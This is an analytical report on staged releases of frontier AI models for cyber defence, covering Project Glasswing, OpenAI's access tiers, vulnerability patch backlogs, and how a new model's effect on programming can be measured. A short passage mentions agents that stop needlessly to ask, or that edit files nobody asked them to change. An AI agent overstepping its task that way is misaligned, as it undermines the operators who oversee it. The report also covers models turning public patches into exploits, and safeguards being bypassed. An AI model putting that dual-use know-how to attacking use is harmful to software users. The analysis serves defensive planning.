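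A developer with well-prepared recipients therefore has to warn the people downstream before the first stage, even if it might otherwise have waited until just before the last. It also has to interpret its results carefully, because results from 50 expert teams overstate what an ordinary customer will achieve. They also provide little evidence about misuse, because the developer chose those teams for being trustworthy.

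### Four ways to set the stages

The most familiar method is to choose who gets the model first, but the developer's aims can conflict. A developer that wants a small first stage, so that it can observe the model safely, should pick a few organisations that will make slow progress with it. If it wants as many flaws as possible fixed before attackers have a similar model, it should pick the best-prepared organisations it can find. This is often the right choice for a security model, but the developer can't then expect the first stage's effects to be small.

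Limits on volume slow even a well-prepared recipient. The developer can cap how much text the model processes each week, or how many findings go to any one project. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes the second kind of limit, in which the company agrees on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. A cap protects much less against misuse, since an attacker may need only one good exploit.

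OpenAI defines its stages by the tasks it permits. Its Daybreak programme for security work has had two tiers since August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and validating patches, while Daybreak Red adds more advanced defensive tasks and offensive ones. Approval loosens the safeguards on only some of what a customer does. In OpenAI's coding app, for example, an approved user turns on reduced refusals for a particular request, according to OpenAI's help pages. A search for flaws looks much the same whether the person owns the software or plans to attack it, so the developer still has to check who is asking and why.

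The fourth method gives everyone the model but blocks some of its abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Such safeguards also stop legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer has in effect made an unplanned general release.

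### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. (Press reports of about 40 probably left out the dozen partners that Anthropic named at launch.) The partners make software that much of the internet depends on, and several already had strong security teams.

In its first progress report, on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. That is an average of about 200 per partner after roughly a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

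These are findings, and Anthropic did not say how many in total the partners had fixed. There is some evidence of fixes, though. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Mozilla had shipped its Firefox fixes. A first stage with 50 recipients visibly affected software used by a large share of the world's internet users.

Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The Cloud Security Alliance mistakenly counts the open-source reports as part of the partners' 10,000, which makes the share of fixed flaws look smaller than it was. The partners' count includes only serious flaws in their own software, while this table covers open-source flaws of every severity.

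| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| *Projects that received reports* | *281* | *680* |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts each distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces as a candidate, before anyone has checked it. The next step, which Anthropic calls disclosure, means a report to the maintainers rather than publication, as Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures include findings by other Claude models.

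Most of the fall from 23,019 to 1,596 came from candidates still waiting to be checked, so it doesn't measure how many were false alarms. The model rated 6,202 of the May candidates high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587, or 91 percent, were real. They confirmed only 1,094, or 62 percent of those examined, as high or critical.

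Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported by 22 May, or 14 percent, compared with 6 percent across all severities. They had patched 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, or 2 percent, so they seem to have worked on the dangerous ones first. Another 827 serious flaws had passed the check but had not yet reached the maintainers.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the low number of patches besides the unexpired 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to notice those changes itself. The reports were also going to people who already had too much to do.

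The 90-day period became a weaker explanation for the low patch rate over time. In November, over five months later, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 percent, which was double the earlier rate but still low. Many of those reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some were probably false. But Anthropic also writes that some high- and critical-severity reports have passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and that it is giving those maintainers another 30 days.

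VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compares only 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which gives the details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends and so may lag behind the total of 629. VulnCheck's own count of 442 public vulnerability records that it credits to Anthropic also suggests that 217 is too low. The 37,966 candidates include tens of thousands that Anthropic had not yet reported, so nobody could have patched them. Even with these corrections, the criticism that finding has far outpaced fixing still holds.

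In his essay on Mythos, the security technologist Bruce Schneier raises a different doubt, about whether the model was as far ahead of others as Anthropic's decision to restrict it implied. AISLE's tests of small models support his doubt about recognising flaws, but Cloudflare's tests count against his doubt about proving that an attacker could exploit one, the ability a developer has most reason to restrict.

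Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Four months later, it wrote that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

### How long a head start has to be

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a capability before attackers had it. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before it ends.

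Suppose a company's software contains 400 flaws that the new model can find. The company fixes 20 a week, and attackers get an equally good model after ten weeks. By then the company has fixed 200 flaws and 200 remain. If N is the number of findable flaws, T the length of the head start in weeks, and d and f the numbers that the company can find and fix each week, the number remaining is

R = N − T × min(d, f),

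or zero if the result is negative. The slower of the two rates sets the pace, as this table shows for a ten-week head start.

| Found per week | Fixed per week | Remaining after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 200 |
| 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 300 |

Finding flaws four times as fast doesn't change the total, but doubling the number of fixes clears them all. A better model would help more than extra engineers only in the last row, where engineers are waiting for flaws to fix.

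Faster finding can still help the company choose what to fix first. Suppose 100 of the 400 flaws would let an attacker take over a machine. A company that finds 200 flaws a week always has enough of these serious flaws to work on, and fixes all 100 in five weeks. A company that finds only 20 a week will have found about 50 of them when the head start ends. Both companies will then have 200 flaws left, but the second will be in much more danger because about 50 of its remaining flaws are serious.

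A fix protects users only after they install it. If installation takes two weeks, only the fixes finished in the first eight weeks are in place when attackers catch up, and users still face 240 flaws. Cutting installation to one week protects them from another 20, the same benefit as an extra week of head start.

The open-source figures are a much larger example of the situation in the first two rows. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws and learned of about 23 patches a week. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, clearing them would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is crude because the 680 projects work at very different speeds and some reports will turn out to be false or unimportant, but no plausible correction would bring it down to ten weeks.

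### What ends a head start

Developers can't control how long a head start lasts, because other companies are working on similar models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and that day XBOW judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.5's release did not completely end the head start. XBOW's comparison covered only finding flaws in web applications, and in AISI's simulated network attacks the newer version of Mythos Preview did somewhat better than GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, and a rival's release ends a head start only to the extent that attackers can use the rival model for attacks.

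Attackers face no such obstacle with an open-weight model, because they can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Counting from April, a gap of four to seven months would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap is an average over AISI's tests and Mythos Preview was unusually strong.

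Defenders can also shorten their own head start by publishing fixes, because a skilled reader can compare the code before and after a patch and work out what was wrong. Users are exposed during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching them. The gap used to matter less because few people had the skill to exploit it quickly. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security patches, the model produced working exploits from 8 of them. It also produced 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

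By October, an open-weight model could do this too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe experiments by the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Given only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

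The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, so $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack once it has been developed. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Even so, many criminal groups can afford $100,000, and a developer planning a head start should assume that attackers will work out some flaws from their patches within a day or two.

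Mozilla gave its own warning in October, in a blog post by its engineer Bobby Holley. According to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some of the bugs that Mozilla had found and fixed with help from stronger models. Mozilla also believes that early access to those models let it remove many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. This head start protected users who had already updated, but those who had not were at greater risk.

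Mozilla is responding by making each patch less useful to attackers. It has gone back to keeping the tests for a fix secret until the fix ships, because a test can reveal how the bug works. It also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times. An attacker normally needs flaws in more than one layer, so studying one patch would reveal only part of what an attack requires. Mozilla has set no date for staggering its fixes, and Holley notes that browsers still need several days of testing before release and that users don't always update immediately.

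Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadlines because flaws don't stay secret as long as they used to. From 1 January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws. Until then, the limit is 90 days for both. Anthropic says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it is seeing more of these rediscoveries. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, though such a steep rise probably also reflects a change in record-keeping.

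### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different plans. One week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners, OpenAI added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving more powerful capabilities to users who pass stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of that model's successor.

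OpenAI's plan reached more defenders, including those without the standing to become Anthropic partners. It also gave OpenAI more people to vet and monitor. Anthropic could monitor 50 organisations closely, but every other defender had to wait while rivals and attackers caught up. The plans also suited different models. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a less restricted version of an existing model, while Mythos Preview was a large advance, so a mistake about who should get it could have done more harm.

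In May, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On 9 June, nine weeks after the start of Project Glasswing, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. Anthropic had moved from staging the release by who could use the model to staging it by what the model would do for them. Judging by the open-source figures, most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

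OpenAI faced a harder decision in August, when its next model, Astra, showed a level of hacking ability in safety tests that the company considers critical. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and a few days later gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its existing model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents the release of GPT-5.6-Cyber as a way to equip defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale.

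Giving defenders a less restricted older model carries less risk than giving them the new one early. With the older model, they can fix the easier flaws, build their pipelines and train reviewers, but they can't fix flaws that only the new model can find. GPT-6 Cyber produced so many more Linux exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol that preparing with the older model would probably have left most of the flaws unfixed.

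By the autumn, the two companies' plans were very similar. Both sold a general model with strict safeguards and offered vetted users fewer restrictions. Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three tiers on 6 October, each with access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers in November. Unlike the head start in April, this arrangement has no clear end date. Defenders can get more help from the models than other users can for as long as the safeguards hold and no open-weight model offers the same ability.

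### Whether small maintainers are left out

Many companies build their products on free software that a few volunteers maintain. A staged release that starts with large technology companies can leave those volunteers facing better-equipped attackers without having had the tools themselves. Even Daniel Stenberg, who leads the very widely used project curl, could not count on early access and waited a long time for a scan of its code. OpenAI's rules also consider an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A large vendor can demonstrate this more easily, though the maintainer of an important library has a good case too.

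In Anthropic's defence, maintainers can benefit from a model without having access to it. Anthropic scanned the open-source projects itself and, for much of its reporting, paid outside firms to remove false alarms. Giving hundreds of small projects access would have made the model harder to protect, and the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down did not need a faster way to find bugs.

The stronger part of the complaint is about who does the remaining work. Anthropic's figures suggest that having people to fix flaws mattered more than having the best model. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact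 that the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Anthropic's later help goes only partly in that direction. In October it launched OSS Scanner, the free scanning service that curl joined. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the service sends reports no person has reviewed, though only to projects that opt in. VulnCheck objects that this shifts checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. That's true, but some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports, and a project with a good automatic test may prefer fast reports to polished ones.

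Anthropic also includes a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can, offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, and supports an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort reports. These measures reduce the work for each flaw, but a project still needs someone with the knowledge and authority to accept a change, and the new 30-day limit will give that person less time. The limit doesn't apply to unreviewed findings, and Anthropic will negotiate a longer one when a fix is unusually hard. A developer that wants small projects to benefit from the first stage should pay for reviewers and fixes as well as scans, and let each project decide how many reports it receives.

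### When to move to the next stage

The developer should decide whether to wait another week by estimating how many flaws recipients would fix in that time. In the ten-week example, each week removes 20 of the company's 400 flaws, which may well justify a delay. If recipients fix only one or two serious flaws a week, waiting protects few people, and the developer should put its effort into helping them fix more. This test is better than waiting until the first group has fixed everything it found. For the open-source projects in Anthropic's scan, that rule would have kept Mythos Preview restricted for years, because the backlog was still growing in November.

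The developer should count a flaw as fixed only when most users have installed the fix. It should also count serious flaws separately, since a high total can hide a lack of progress on them.

Waiting also loses value as attackers gain similar tools. Each month, the developer can test the strongest rival and open-weight models in the same harnesses it uses for its own model. If an open-weight model does equally well, restricting the new model no longer keeps that ability from attackers and mainly holds back defenders still waiting for access. If the only model that does as well is a rival's with good safeguards, the developer still has some reason to wait.

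Before the developer gives a new group of users access, it needs evidence that the safeguards for that group work in the strongest harness available, against as many attempts as a determined attacker would make. Vetted security teams can get the model sooner than the public, because the developer relies less on safeguards when it knows who the users are.

The developer should also estimate how much work the next group of recipients will create for others. Suppose a second stage adds 150 organisations, and each reports 20 flaws a week, spread across the same 100 open-source projects. Each project will then receive an average of 30 more reports a week. If each can handle only ten more, the developer could admit 50 organisations at first, or admit all 150 and cap the number of reports each may send.

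Before the first stage starts, the developer should write these conditions down and set dates for reviewing them, because commercial pressure to expand will grow once customers have seen the results. The plan also needs conditions for going back a stage, such as a confirmed case of misuse or a new harness that takes the model past its safety margin. Going back is only a partial remedy, because the developer can close accounts and tighten safeguards within hours but can't recover exploits that users have already produced.

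## Tracking a new model's effect in software development

Once an AI developer releases a model to the public, most programmers get it through a tool they already use. They leave dated records of much of what they do with it, so software development is one of the easiest places to see how much a release changes and how soon.

### How a new model reaches programmers

Many coding tools let programmers choose a model from a menu, so they switch when they notice a new one and want to try it. Other software requests a model by a general name, such as the name of a product line, and switches automatically when the supplier assigns that name to a newer version. A team that wants to choose when to switch can request a specific dated version instead. In a large company, an administrator may set the default model, so thousands of programmers can switch on the same morning or all wait for the same security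 review.

ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 is an extreme case of a supplier choosing for its users. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users, and removed older models such as GPT-4o. Many users complained. Some missed GPT-4o's manner, and others got poor answers because GPT-5's automatic switcher broke down for part of the first day. Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers and let them choose between versions of GPT-5.

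Three days after the release, Sam Altman reported that 7 percent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, and that the share among Plus subscribers had risen from 7 to 24 percent. Nearly everyone had the new model within days, but on any one day most didn't use its ability to reason at length. OpenAI also kept the older models available through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, so a company's coding pipeline changed models only when the company decided to change it.

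### What to measure

A team tracking a release should measure, in order, how much use moves to the new model, how much work people attempt, how much of it they accept, and how much of the accepted work they later have to undo or repair. The later measures are closer to a real-world effect, but they take longer to collect.

Routing services, which pass requests from many customers to many models, have data on how much each model is used. Their customers like having a choice of models, so they probably switch sooner than a bank with a single supplier. These services often measure use by the amount of text each model handles, which overstates the use of models that produce long reasoning. Suppose a quarter of all tasks move to a new model that uses three times as much text per task as the others. Its share of the text is 3 × 0.25 / (3 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 50 percent, twice its share of tasks.

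The best source for measuring work attempted is a code repository's record of every saved change (a commit) and every request to add changes to the project (a pull request). In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub at about 4 percent. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure separates people who started using an agent from people whose agent got a better model. Repository records also don't identify agent-written code that a programmer commits without a label, and outsiders can't see private projects.

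Accepted work includes merged pull requests, closed tasks and releases. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, argues that there is no objective measure of how fast a team works, because features, bugs and tasks have no standard size. A team can still compare itself with its own past if it divides work in the same way, but agents make it easy to split one change into five. Code that passes tests may also be rejected. METR's *研究笔记*, a list of its research notes, summarises a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the agent-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

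To measure later defects, a team can count the merged changes that someone reverses or repairs within, say, 60 days. The team needs to follow every change for the same length of time, because newer changes will otherwise look better just from having had less time to fail. Bug reports are a poor substitute because their number also rises when people search harder for bugs, as happened with Firefox. Good public data are rare. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used detailed GitHub records but could infer quality only indirectly, from what users did with the finished apps.

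Surveys can cover private projects, but they measure what people believe. A May survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because a person can finish a task much faster without the result being worth much more to the team. Company disclosures draw on better records, but the company chooses the definitions and which results to publish.

A team should also leave the first week or two after a change out of its estimate, because activity is unusual then. In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers who started using an agent alongside their own work made 259 percent more commits than expected in the first week, probably because they were experimenting. The increase later settled at about 110 percent. Those developers were adopting a new tool, but people may well experiment with a new model too.

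### Better models in tools that people already had

The clearest public evidence of a sudden effect in programming comes from developers who were already using Claude Code when its models improved. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted it within three weeks of its launch in February 2025. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, which removes seasonal effects such as a quiet December. The adopters' extra commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November.

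Practice would more likely produce a slow rise than a sharp one nine months after adoption, since people get better at using a tool gradually. Demirer and colleagues also found no later rise among early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change during the study. The Claude Code result is limited because the data stop on 22 December, about four weeks after the release, and because people who try a tool in its first three weeks are unusually keen. Anthropic could also have improved the harness in the same weeks, so some of the rise may not be due to the model.

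This evidence fits Andrej Karpathy's account that coding agents began to work in December 2025. But it concerns commits, and the gains shrink as the work gets closer to users. The table gives Demirer and colleagues' estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level compared with before adoption |
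|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The eightfold rise in lines of code that Narayanan and Kapoor cite came from agents that work alongside a person. Those agents alone raised releases by only 20 percent. All of these figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Working alongside agents raised commits by 62 percent among the most active quarter of developers and by 217 percent among the least active quarter. A company of full-time programmers should therefore expect a smaller gain than the average.

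The number of new apps has also risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them.

Companies show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Finished tasks and projects rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. They found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

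Reviewers seem to be the reason. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer, left more comments, and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The effects on code are smaller than in the GitHub study partly because Chen and Stratton measure whole firms, including employees who never used the tools.

Neither study measures how a single model release changed finished work, and both end before the stronger models of mid-2026. Those models may produce code that needs less review, or do more of the reviewing. For now, there is good evidence that a better model can, within weeks, change how much code people write, but little evidence that it changes the output of finished software as quickly.

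### Ninety percent of the code

Anthropic, which uses Claude throughout the company, reports much larger changes. It published its filing for a share sale in October 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) led with Claude's share of the code. According to the amended filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

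The share had been in the low single digits in February 2025 and above 80 percent in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that the 80 percent covered code for the company's production systems, and that managers already put the total at over 90 percent including scripts and experiments. Some of the apparent rise since May may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

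The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative about growth in total code as it approaches 100 percent. If engineers still write as much by hand as they did in 2024, a share of 80 percent means five times as much code in total, 90 percent means ten times as much, and about 98 percent means forty-five times as much. A reported share of "over 90 percent" could therefore mean anything from just over ten times as much code to forty-five times as much or more.

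The amount of code per person is more useful for dating the change. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose modelling some colleagues dispute, gives Anthropic's figures as 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The next figure, from the filing, is over 45 times the old level, more than a fivefold rise in one quarter. Stronger models may explain much of the rise, but the filing might also count code or engineers differently.

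Even if lines are counted consistently, writing 45 times as much code does not make someone 45 times as productive. Models can use more lines for the same functionality. Kwa finds that developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Because AI makes code easier to write, people also build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, which is nice to have but adds little to the research. Researchers also spend much of their time on other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments.

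Kwa estimates the overall gain from a simple economic model. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and the amount of code has risen by a factor M, then total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β.

With half the time spent on coding and 8 times the code, U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old and that AI doesn't help with anything else. If AI does help with other work, the true gain would be larger. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

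The result for 8 times the code barely depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each kind of work is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Kwa's estimate is 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 at an elasticity of 2. With 45 times the code, the same model gives 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 in the simple version and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2. The larger the increase in code, the harder it is to estimate output without also measuring the rest of the work.

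Other measures suggest a much smaller change than the code does. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in the spring, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. METR then spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October. Its main finding was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

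Building better models takes computing power as well as staff time, so each researcher's productivity could more than double even if the pace only doubles. The estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

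### From METR's 2025 trial to its 2026 pilot

Experiments that assign tools at random avoid many of these problems. In METR's best-known one, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a strong reason to distrust surveys that rely on developers' own estimates of speed.

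That result came from tools that are now several generations old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so both include zero.

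METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the study was missing the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took.

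A reanalysis supports METR's suspicion about the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. If developers withheld mainly such tasks, including them would have raised the overall figure.

A programmer who already uses an agent wants to know how a new model compares with the old one, so by 2026 comparing work with and without AI was also the wrong test for a release. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports METR's latest experiment, which compared two models directly. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a program for training models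 run faster.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so nobody could opt out to avoid working without it, and participants could not choose easier tasks. The experiment is the closest thing to a controlled model swap in which people still do part of the work.

METR calls the experiment a pilot, and it covers one task with a clear numerical score. Many programming jobs have no such score, and the experiment leaves out review, merging and release. The time saved can also exaggerate the difference in results. If most of the improvement comes in the first few hours, someone who makes those gains 3.6 hours sooner may end the day with a program that is only slightly faster. The pilot is good evidence that a new model can nearly double the speed of work on one suitable task, but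 a company would need its own records to find out how much of its work resembles that task.

### When a swap makes things worse

A better model can still do worse in a particular pipeline, for example if the harness was built to correct the old model's habits. An instruction to reread the whole file before every edit may have helped a careless model. A new model that follows instructions more strictly may reread files hundreds of times in one task, so the team pays for a slower agent whose code is no better.

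Models also differ in when they act and when they stop to ask. *Why model changes are system changes* describes an agent that summarised newsletters from an email inbox every morning. It worked with GPT-5.4, but with Gemini Flash 2.5 and the same harness, tools and prompt, it immediately stopped and asked how to get into the inbox. The replacement in this case was an older model, but a new model can also ask more often than its predecessor, and nobody is there to answer when a pipeline runs overnight. Too much initiative is harder to spot, because an agent that edits files nobody asked it to change still appears to be working.

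When a team tries a new model on past jobs, it should check the agent's results and also its behaviour, including how many files it changed, how often it asked for help and how much text it used.

A coding agent sometimes gets worse because of its harness, not the model. The companies and volunteers who make coding harnesses update them constantly, and many harnesses install new versions automatically. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that four of the five harnesses they studied had 10 to 18 releases a week. Users often complain that an agent has become worse after an update, and they usually blame the model.

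Ben Sghaier and colleagues isolated the effect of the harness by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one unchanged model, hosted on their own server. Each release tried to fix the same 50 software bugs twice. The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5 percent and showed no significant trend. It ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with the high in one of the earliest versions. The amount of text per task grew from about 391,000 tokens in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

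In one case, an update released a day after the previous version increased the amount of text by 52 percent, while the share of bugs fixed stayed at 26 percent. Two changes in the update rewrote the search tools and the way the harness passed results back to the model. Both passed all of the project's automatic tests, which checked whether the software ran correctly but not how well the agent worked.

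The study covers a single harness and a fairly small model, and 50 bugs are too few to detect a modest improvement. With two attempts at each bug, chance alone could also move a release's score by a few points. Still, a user who saw the success rate drop or the bill jump by half overnight could reasonably, but mistakenly, have thought the supplier had changed the model.

The same confusion can make a new model look better than it is. At ten releases a week, a harness will have changed about 40 times in the four weeks around a model's launch. A team that wants to measure the model's effect should turn off automatic updates before switching models and record the harness version with every job. It should also keep the old model available until the new one has handled a few weeks of real work, though suppliers eventually retire old models.

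### Twice the output and a fifth more merged work

Suppose a company's agents propose 100 code changes a week. Its reviewers can check up to 120, so they read all 100 and accept 80 percent. The company then switches its agents to a new model, and they propose 200 changes a week of the same average quality.

| Each week | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 200 | +100% |
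| Changes reviewed | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Changes merged | 80 | 96 | +20% |
| Merged, then reversed within 60 days | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| *Merged and kept* | *76* | *90* | *+18%* |
| Added to the queue for review | 0 | 80 | |

Output has doubled, but merged work has risen by only 20 percent because the reviewers had time to review just 20 more changes. They are now fully occupied and miss slightly more mistakes, so the company now has to reverse about 6 percent of merged changes, up from 5 percent.

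The company should calculate the acceptance rate from reviewed changes only. Reviewers still accept 80 percent of the changes they read, but the share of all proposed changes that are merged has fallen from 80 to 48 percent because some have not been reviewed. A manager who looks only at that share may decide that the new model is worse.

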